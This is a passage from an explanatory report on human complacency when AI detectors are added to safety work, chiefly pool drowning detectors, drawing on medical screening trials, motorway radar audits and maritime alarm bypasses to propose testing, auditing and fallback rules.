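When the detector fails or the cameras can't see, the lifeguard has to watch the pool as well as before the detector was installed. A 2025 study of colonoscopy suggests that the lifeguard might not. Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using an AI to find adenomas, growths that can become bowel cancer. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before it arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards.

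Sánchez gives several reasons for caution. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so differences in the patients, the season or a longer trend could explain some of the fall. Three months is also too short to show a lasting loss. Even if the AI caused the decline, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully, or the centres may have changed how they worked. The remedy depends on the cause, because practice restores a lost skill but may not make doctors search more carefully.

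The AI's benefit while it is running is better established. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which using the AI raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A centre therefore has little reason to give up the AI because of the Polish result, but it has good reason to keep measuring how often its doctors find adenomas without it.

There is no comparable study of lifeguards. If the example pool's lifeguard lost about a fifth of detections, as the Polish doctors did, the lifeguard's miss rate when working alone would rise from 10% to 29%. The pool would then be much less safe when the detector was out of service than it was before the detector was installed.

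### Large trials in breast screening

Sweden's MASAI trial is the strongest evidence against alarm about complacency. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists. The AI sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it, and their reading workload was 44% lower with the AI.

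Those figures alone can't rule out harm from omission, because a cancer that both the AI and the radiologist overlook doesn't appear in either count. Women or their doctors may later find such cancers between screenings, and these are called interval cancers. If radiologists were overlooking many cancers because the AI had not marked them, interval cancers should have become more common.

Sánchez reports that in the trial's final results, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 with standard reading. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that this 12% reduction was not statistically significant. The uncertainty ranges from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, which rules out a large increase but not a small one. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with the AI and 73.8% without it, and the false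 alarm rate among healthy women was equally low.

Other large studies also found more cancers with AI, though they did not assign women at random. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports 6.7 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it in a German study of 463,094 women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 with AI in a Korean study where each mammogram had only one reader, just as the example pool has only one lifeguard.

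These results are compatible with the experiment by Taib and colleagues. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI misses 15% of cancers and that radiologists' miss rate on those cancers rises by 32 percentage points, as it did for the NHS readers. That adds about five points to the overall miss rate. If the AI's marks on the other 85% of cancers lower the overall miss rate by more than that, the programme still finds more cancers. An AI can probably do this, because it finds many cancers that people overlook. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of 115,973 NHS mammograms, Google's system detected a quarter of the cancers that had surfaced between screenings.

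Pools may not get the same result. In MASAI, a radiologist still had to open every mammogram and record a decision, usually while doing nothing else. Nothing makes a lifeguard look at every part of the water, and no record shows which parts they missed. The trials show that a detector and a watchful person can do better together if the work is organised so that the person keeps looking.

### A watching duty separate from the detector

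The best-supported way to keep supervisors watching is to give them no other work, since people in the flight simulators who only had to monitor noticed the automation's failures. At a pool, the lifeguard on watch wouldn't sell tickets, tidy equipment or teach, even after the detector has worked well for months. This is also the easiest rule for an owner to check.

The duty should be specific enough that supervisors can't fulfill it just by waiting for the detector's alarm. For example, a lifeguard could be told to scan the whole pool, including the bottom, every ten seconds, rather than to "stay vigilant," which leaves the interval up to the lifeguard. The lifeguard might also count the swimmers in each area every few minutes and compare each count with the last. None of the experiments tested counting, and it could distract the lifeguard from a struggling swimmer, so an owner should try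 it in staged emergencies first.

The evidence for rotating lifeguards is weaker. Complacency appeared after about 20 minutes in the 1993 experiment, and in another experiment people with several tasks were less likely to notice a single failure if it came late in a session. This suggests moving lifeguards to a new post or giving them a break within about 20 minutes, but neither experiment tested whether a break restores attention. The example pool has only one lifeguard, so its owner would have to pay for a second or clear the water during breaks.

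### Looking before seeing the AI's result

In the aneurysm study, Kim and colleagues told readers to look at the AI's marks before the original scan, which may have encouraged them to follow the marks. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, by contrast, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI could then send a case to a joint discussion even if neither had flagged it (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). This combination found more cancers than the two radiologists alone.

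Reading each case before seeing the AI's result protects the radiologist's search, because there is no result to react to yet. Radiologists may still relax if they know that the AI will check the case later, but they can't tell which cases it has found unremarkable.

A lifeguard can't finish searching before the AI starts, because the scene never stops. Delaying alerts to let the lifeguard look first would use up the ten spare seconds. The nearest equivalent is to send the alerts to someone else. Suppose the duty manager receives them while the lifeguard scans without a watch, and the manager leaves 10% of true alerts unanswered. If the lifeguard scans as carefully as before the installation, the two together miss about 4.8% of drownings in the glare example, compared with 7.6% when the alerts go to a lifeguard who has relaxed to an h′ of 0.30.

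The drawback is that the manager takes 55 seconds to reach the swimmer, leaving only five to spare, and has to leave reception for five false alarms a day. An owner might therefore run only one session a week this way. These sessions would give lifeguards practice without alerts and show whether they still notice trouble as quickly as they used to.

### Seeded tests for lifeguards

Airports use software that inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of real bags. After the screener reports or misses the object, the software reveals that it was a test. The method makes threats less rare and gives immediate feedback, which should help with the rare-target effect, at least in theory. It also measures how many threats each screener finds.

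Peltier and Becker describe how difficult it has been to reduce people's tendency to miss rare targets. In seven experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried measures that included having two people search together, making people respond more slowly and adding more common targets. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection of the rare ones. It also raised false alarms, so people had probably become more willing to report a target without getting better at spotting one.

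Extra false alarms mean that a baggage screener opens more bags and a lifeguard walks over to check more swimmers, which is a minor burden for the lifeguard if somebody else can watch the rest of the pool. Making lifeguards more suspicious could therefore be useful even if d′ doesn't improve. But a pool can't approach the frequencies in those experiments. One dummy a week would give the example pool 104 staged drownings for each real incident, but only one for every 7,000 harmless dives, breath-holds and floats.

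Drills with a dummy may be more useful for measuring whether lifeguards are scanning the water than for giving them practice. For the measurement to work, the software must withhold its alert for the dummy, because otherwise a lifeguard who has stopped looking could pass by responding to the alert on their watch. It must still send alerts for real swimmers. The usual precautions for staged emergencies apply, including having a second person guard the water.

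Withholding the alert makes every trial a test of whether the lifeguard notices an event without help, so the owner no longer has to run 150 trials to get 30 that the detector misses. The measured value will still be somewhat better than the true h′, because events that the detector really misses tend to be harder to see. Placing dummies in glare and in corners where the detector has done badly reduces this difference.

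The owner should run the same test in some sessions where the lifeguard knows the detector is off. If lifeguards take much longer to notice the dummy when they think the detector is on, they have begun to rely on it. Comparing times will reveal this sooner than counting misses. For illustration, if noticing times have a standard deviation of 40 seconds, about 60 trials in each condition would be enough to detect a 20-second difference four times out of five.

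Staged tests can also show who needs help. In Peltier and Becker's experiment, students who did well with frequent targets also tended to do well with rare ones (correlation 0.67). So a lifeguard's score in weekly tests with dummies may be a fair guide to how they compare with colleagues, even if it overestimates their real performance.

### Practice with failures, and accountability

Seeing automation fail seems to keep supervisors more watchful than being told that it can. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), some of the 24 participants experienced rare failures of a diagnostic aid during training. They later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Participants could verify that advice, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about hazards that a detector never flags.

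Classroom training in AI offers less protection. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received some deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received none. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect the doctors from the wrong suggestions.

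A pool can train its lifeguards on its own detector's failures. They could watch clips of staged drownings that the detector missed, then stand at the poolside while a colleague acts out the same behaviour in the same place and no alert comes. This would teach them where to look and that the detector is fallible. They need to repeat the exercise, because the memory of one failure will fade over months without a missed drowning.

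Telling people they are responsible has had disappointing results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers made some airline pilots accountable for their performance in simulated flights, with no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. That difference may reflect the kind of pilot who feels accountable, so it doesn't show that an employer can create the feeling. In hiring, reminding people that the final decision was theirs did not help either, according to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*.

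Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots sometimes remembered seeing signals that had never appeared. So a lifeguard's sincere statement that "I was scanning the whole time" is weak evidence, as is a supervisor's impression that a team is attentive. Timed tests with dummies give stronger evidence, but they help only if managers use the results to change posts, shifts and training. If a slow result leads straight to punishment, staff will have a reason to warn each other when a test is coming.

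Royal Life Saving Australia's *Super-powering Lifeguards* (2023) includes a statement in which delegates at a 2023 drowning-prevention workshop ask pools to address complacency in patrons as well as lifeguards. A parent who reads at the entrance that AI is monitoring the water may look up from a phone less often. The break-even sum includes only the lifeguard and the detector, so it would leave out this loss of parents' attention. A sign that mentions the cameras should also tell parents that the system misses some drownings and that they must keep small children within reach.

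## Checking for missed hazards once the detector is in use

A miss rate measured before a detector goes into service describes the pool as it was on the day of the test. Over the following months, a cleaner may knock a camera, the manager may hang a banner, or the supplier may install new software. Any of these can increase the misses, and the alarm log won't show it. For example, if a camera slowly clouds over, the detector picks up fewer swimmers, whether or not they are in danger. False alarms might then fall from five a day to three, and an owner who read only the log would think the detector had improved.

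### Four places to look

The log leaves out anything the detector didn't flag, so the owner has to look for misses in other records. The results of daily dummy tests, which ISO 20380 already requires, are the quickest to collect. These tests will soon reveal a camera that has stopped working, but they only check detection of a dummy in an empty pool.

Staff can also review randomly chosen footage that set off no alarm. This works badly for very rare hazards. If staff at the example pool watched 1% of all footage, they would have a 1% chance of seeing any particular missed drowning. The detector misses one about every ten years, so they would find one every 1,000 years on average. They should instead look for a more common event that the detector ought to pick up, such as a swimmer who stays underwater without moving for ten seconds.

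Reviewers can save time by watching a larger share of the clips that nearly set off an alarm, as long as they correct for this when estimating the total number of missed events. Suppose they watch all 200 clips that scored just below the threshold and a random 100 of the other 10,000. They find six missed events in the first group and one in the second. Each clip in the random sample represents 100 clips, so the estimate is 6 + 100 = 106 missed events. This is rough, because one missed event in 100 clips is compatible with anything from about three to 545 among the 10,000. By that estimate, though, reviewers who watched only the near-alarms would have overlooked most of the missed events.

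Incident and near-miss reports cover the events that matter most. A useful report records when the swimmer got into trouble, who noticed first, and whether an alert came before or after that person noticed. Someone has to save the footage the same day, since the recorder may delete it within a week. ISO 20380 requires pools to keep 30 days of alarm data, but according to ukactive, nobody checks that they do. Some events will always be missing from the reports, because a swimmer who recovers unaided may tell no one and a lifeguard who expects blame may not write anything down.

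The owner could also run a second detector silently over the same water and review only the events where the two disagree. The second detector should share as little as possible with the first, or it will tend to miss the same swimmers.

### Estimating the misses from two sources

Comparing two incomplete records can give an estimate of how many events are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark some of the fish, release them and see what share of a second catch is marked.

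Suppose that over several months a detector finds 40 events of a chosen kind, staff find 30 without its help, and 24 events are on both lists. These figures are illustrative. The detector found 24 of the staff's 30 events, or 80%. If those 30 are typical of all events, its 40 finds are 80% of the total:

total = 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

| | Staff found | Staff missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector found | 24 | 16 | 40 |
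| Detector missed | 6 | 4 (estimated) | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The detector missed an estimated 10 of 50 events, or 20%, including about four that staff also missed. Because staff found only 30 events, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 39%.

The estimate assumes that an event the staff missed is no harder for the detector to detect than one they found. Glare breaks this assumption because it hides swimmers from both the staff and the detector. The next table has the same lists of 40, 30 and 24, but a larger true total.

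| Conditions | Events | Detector found | Staff found | Both found | Neither found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 36 | 33 | 24 | 22 | 1 |
| Glare | 21 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 57 | 40 | 30 | 24 | 11 |

There were 57 events, 11 of which nobody saw, and the detector's miss rate is 30%. The simple calculation gave 50 events and a miss rate of 20% because most of the events that staff found were easy ones, which the detector is also good at catching.

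Calculating separately for clear conditions and glare gives the right answer here, 36 + 21. But the glare figure depends on only two shared events, and a third would have lowered the estimate from 21 to 14. No calculation can estimate the number of events in a corner that neither the cameras nor the lifeguard can see, so the owner should treat the two-source result as a minimum.

Staff must also notice events independently of the alarms. If they add ten events that they noticed only because the watch buzzed, their list grows to 40, its overlap with the detector's list grows to 34, and the detector's apparent miss rate falls to 15%. Recording whether staff noticed each event before the alarm prevents this. Poor record-keeping can instead raise the estimated miss rate, because if staff write down the wrong time, one event may look like two and the overlap shrinks.

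### Stopped vehicles on England's motorways

National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways, is one of the few organisations that publish how many hazards their detectors miss in service. It has turned the hard shoulder into a traffic lane on some motorways, so a car that breaks down may stop in the path of other vehicles. Roadside radar tracks traffic and raises an alert when a vehicle stops. Signs upstream then warn of an obstruction, and an operator checks the cameras, closes the lane and sends a patrol.

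National Highways detects stopped vehicles mainly with radar rather than AI, but its record is useful here because it measured the system on real hazards. Staff review 24 hours of recorded CCTV from each stretch of road, note every vehicle that stops and check whether the radar raised an alert.

The company requires the radar to detect at least 80% of stopped vehicles, to do so within 20 seconds, and to keep false alerts below 15% of all alerts. In December 2022 the Office of Rail and Road's *First Annual Assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* reported that the radar was not meeting any of these three requirements. The radars go through acceptance tests when they are installed, but the tests had not prevented these failures.

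| Tests | Stretches tested | Detected | False share of alerts | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in 2022 | 17 | 67.5% | 74.8% | 47.6 seconds |
| 2023 | 21 | 89% | 6% | 12.2 seconds |
| 2024 | 12 | 86% | 6% | 12.9 seconds |
| 2025 | 25 | 85% | 5% | 16.2 seconds |

National Highways updated the software in the first half of 2023. It also changed the test, so the first two rows are not directly comparable. The new method excludes any alert that cannot be fully verified from the footage. The Office of Rail and Road's *Second annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* reports that this excluded 3,286 of 3,850 alerts (85%) in 2023.

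Leaving them out makes sense because operators turn a camera towards a vehicle after an alert, but not towards one the radar missed, so counting every filmed vehicle would make the radar look better than it is. Still, a result based on 15% of the alerts needed checking. The regulator asked whether the software or the new method explained the improvement, and National Highways applied both methods to three stretches before and after the update. Both methods showed better results on all three measures after the update. The Office of Rail and Road's *Annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* adds that a later review of unverified events found similar detection rates. The improvement therefore seems real, though its exact size is unknown.

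Those three stretches were also the first to get the new software, and the radar detected 91% to 97% of stopped vehicles there. The national rate after the full rollout was 89%, so a buyer should expect a somewhat lower detection rate than a pilot site achieves.

The latest figures, from the Office of Rail and Road's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026), show that the radar detected 786 of 926 stopped vehicles in the 2025 tests and met all three national targets. But only 88% of those alerts came within 20 seconds, during which a following car at 70 miles an hour covers about 630 metres. If later alerts count as misses, the radar detected about 75% of stopped vehicles, below the 80% requirement.

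The target for average time hides these late alerts. On one stretch of the M1, between junctions 32 and 35a, the radar detected 13 of 16 stopped vehicles and alerted operators to ten of them within 20 seconds. The average was 47.5 seconds, so the other three alerts must have averaged well over two minutes.

National averages also hide weak sites. Highways Magazine reported that one in four installations fell short of 80% in the 2023 tests. When it also applied the 20-second limit, fewer than half reached the required rate, and the worst reached only 47%. Another part of the M1, between junctions 13 and 16, has missed the detection target three years running. Its 2025 result was 22 out of 29, or 76%. A radar with a true detection rate of 85% would do that badly about one time in eight, so a single result like this is weak evidence of a problem, but three missed targets in a row are harder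 to attribute to chance. National Highways blamed different equipment faults in 2023 and 2024, but a stranded driver is just as exposed whether equipment or software causes the missed detection.

A pool could copy this test's method of starting from the footage and working back to the alerts, but it would need to apply it to more common events. The motorway figures are precise because vehicles stop often, about 37 times a day on each stretch tested. The example pool would take 74 years to record as many incidents. Frequent stops also explain why only 5% of the radar's alerts are false, while almost all of the pool's are.

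One day of footage a year is a small sample even for a motorway, since a fault that begins the day after the test may affect a year of traffic. National Highways is therefore trying out AI software that finds stopped vehicles in CCTV footage, so that it can test the radar for longer than 24 hours. The software would serve as the second, independent detector.

The tests measure detection, but it is harder to show how many injuries the radar prevents. Using a risk model, National Highways estimates that the radar's 2024 performance cut the risk of stopping in a live lane by 57.8%, compared with having no radar. The company will not have enough data before 2028 to judge the real effect of its wider motorway safety plan.

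### How a working detector gets worse

Some of the decline happens without human error. National Highways designs its radar to cover at least 95% of the road, but in 2023 the regulator found that it had no routine check that would show whether growing vegetation was blocking part of the radar's view. The company was still developing one in 2025. The 2023 assessment also counted 2,331 radar faults. About two-thirds were fixed within the required 48 hours, but the average fault lasted 5.3 days.

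A broken alarm can go unnoticed for much longer if nobody tests it. In August 2022 the fishing vessel Hotspur took on water off Alaska and capsized within about 20 minutes of the crew noticing that it was leaning. Its flood alarms had not sounded, most likely because they no longer worked, according to the NTSB (2024). All five people on board survived.

Deliberate changes need a test too, and it should match the change.

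| Change at a pool | Test before anyone relies on the detector again |
|---|---|
| Someone moves or replaces a camera | Sink a dummy at every position that the camera covers |
| New slide, banner or lighting | Sink dummies around it at the brightest and busiest times |
| New model or threshold | Run saved clips through the old and new versions, then repeat the full dummy test |
| New watches, phones or network | Send a staged alarm to every recipient |
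| New lifeguard post or duties | Time a staged emergency |

Model updates deserve the most suspicion, because a supplier can install one overnight without touching anything at the pool. Suppose the old version missed 40 of 200 saved clips of staged drownings and the new one misses 30. The new version may still miss 12 clips that the old one caught, while catching 22 that the old one missed. If all 12 show small children at the far end, the update has made the pool more dangerous for them. The owner therefore needs a list of the newly missed clips as well as the two totals, and a contract that lets the owner refuse an update or go back to the previous version.

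### Alarms that people switched off

In April 2016 the fishing boat Louisa sank at anchor off Mingulay, in Scotland's Outer Hebrides, and three men died. According to *Safety flyer to the fishing industry*, from the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), the crew had gone to bed tired while the hold was flooding, probably from a deck hose left running through an open hatch. The hold's flood alarm did not wake them because someone had disabled the sounder in their cabin. When they tried to leave, the liferaft did not inflate because its gas cylinder was empty (MAIB, *Sinking of vivier creel boat Louisa with loss of 3 lives*, 2017).

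*A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* (Houghton, Martinetti and Majumdar, 2024) attributes the disabled alarm to repeated false alarms that woke the crew. If so, the crew solved a real problem but lost their protection while they slept, the only time they depended on it. Had they been awake on deck, they might have noticed the boat settling by the bow.

Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people, had the same complaint. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told investigators that about a year earlier he had found the general alarm "inhibited", so a control panel would show a danger but no alarm would sound across the rig. He said managers did not want false alarms to wake people at 3 a.m., and that he had last objected three days before the explosion (Los Angeles Times' *Safety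 systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010)).

Transocean, the rig's owner, denied that anyone had bypassed the alarms. It said in a statement quoted by Fox News that a person on the bridge monitored them all and sounded the general alarm when necessary, and that too many false alarms can themselves be a safety risk. Having a person decide when to sound the general alarm is defensible if that person has time to act and knows what to do. The US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) casts doubt on both the denial and the design. It found that some gas detectors were bypassed or not working. Gas alarms did reach the bridge, but the crew there had no training or procedure for deciding when to shut down the engines, and nobody shut them down. An immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosion in the engine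 room area.

It is less clear that the inhibited alarm caused deaths. The 11 people who died were last seen on or near the drill floor or around the drilling-mud tanks, and the first explosion followed the first gas alarms very quickly. The case is better evidence of how a bypass becomes normal. According to Williams, the alarm had been inhibited for at least a year, the managers knew, and his objections changed nothing.

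### Bypasses that end by themselves

Staff sometimes have a good reason to silence part of a detector, such as a rescue drill that would set it off. For pools, ISO 20380 lets staff create a temporary zone without detection, but the system must switch detection back on automatically. The standard also forbids any setting that lets staff lengthen the time before an alarm.

Every bypass should have an expiry time, a named person responsible and a substitute for the missing protection, such as a second lifeguard at the affected end of the pool. The display should show the bypass until it ends. If the reason for the bypass still applies when it expires, somebody has to renew it, and a third renewal should go to a manager who can pay for a proper repair. On the Louisa, that repair might have meant fixing whatever caused the false alarms.

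Daily tests alone would take too long to find a forgotten bypass. Suppose the bypass covers one of 24 positions in a pool, and staff sink a dummy at one random position each morning. After 30 days, there is a 28% chance that they still haven't tested that position. If they instead tested all 24 positions in a shuffled order, they would find the bypass within 24 days. If the bypass had an expiry time, it would end automatically within the hour.

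Outside inspectors could check for bypasses that staff have not declared. *Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) describes a proposal by Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, for unannounced audits of AI street cameras. An operator would declare the purpose of each output before releasing it, and auditors would later compare the declaration with what the operator released. These audits are meant to catch misuse of the footage and would not find missed events, because a miss produces no output to audit. But an inspector could make a similar unannounced visit to a pool, bringing a dummy to test the detector, and compare the declared settings and test log with what the detector does.

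### When to restore the full watch or withdraw the detector

Before the detector goes live, the owner should decide which results will mean that people stop relying on it. Once a pool has cut a post or changed a rota, going back costs money, and each bad result is easy to explain away. These trigger values are illustrative and use the example pool's figures, assuming that the detector also misses 20% of dummies.

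| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The detector misses the morning dummy and then three more in other places | Full human watch from opening time until repair and retest |
| It misses 11 or more of the last 30 morning dummies | Full human watch that day, and a full dummy test within a week |
| Somebody finds a swimmer in trouble whom the detector missed | Save the footage, and put full human watch on that area until the cause is known |
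| Lifeguards miss more than 30% of staged emergencies when the alert is withheld | Take away their other duties and retest within a month |
| More than 5% of test alerts go unanswered | Send alerts to someone else, or withdraw the detector |

The first trigger would catch a dead detector the same morning. It would also go off by chance about once every 21 months with a normal detector, which is tolerable. The second trigger is for gradual decline. A normal detector has about a 3% chance of missing 11 or more dummies in a month, while one whose miss rate had doubled to 40% would have a 71% chance.

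The last two values come from the break-even calculation. A limit of 30% leaves some margin below the break-even value of 42%, but at 30% the benefit disappears once more than 5% of true alerts go unanswered.

Lifeguards can usually return to a full watch with the detector still on. Suppose the detector's miss rate has risen to 35%, but the lifeguard scans as carefully as before it was installed and misses only 10% of the swimmers the detector misses. If 2% of alerts go unanswered, the total miss rate is 4.8%, less than half that of the lifeguard alone. Switching the detector off makes sense when its alarms do harm, or when staff keep relying on it after managers have told them not to.

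The full watch must also be available at short notice, even at a pool that has given up a lifeguard's post. National Highways faced a similar problem in 2024, when roadworks forced it to switch off the radar on up to 117 miles of these motorways. It cut the speed limit from 70 to 50 miles an hour, set up dedicated round-the-clock CCTV and offered free vehicle recovery. Slower traffic made each stopped vehicle less dangerous, so the plan did not depend on watching alone. A pool can similarly limit the number of swimmers.

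The fallback should not share the detector's weaknesses. In June 2025, a power cut lasting almost 34 hours disabled the radar, warning signs and cameras along about 1.3 kilometres of the M25, so operators could not have used the cameras there in place of the radar. National Highways reduced speeds and sent out patrols.

The duty manager should be able to order the full watch without asking the owner, who has a financial reason to wait. The watch should end only after the detector passes the test it failed, because a supplier's message that the fault is fixed is not evidence that the detector can find a swimmer again.
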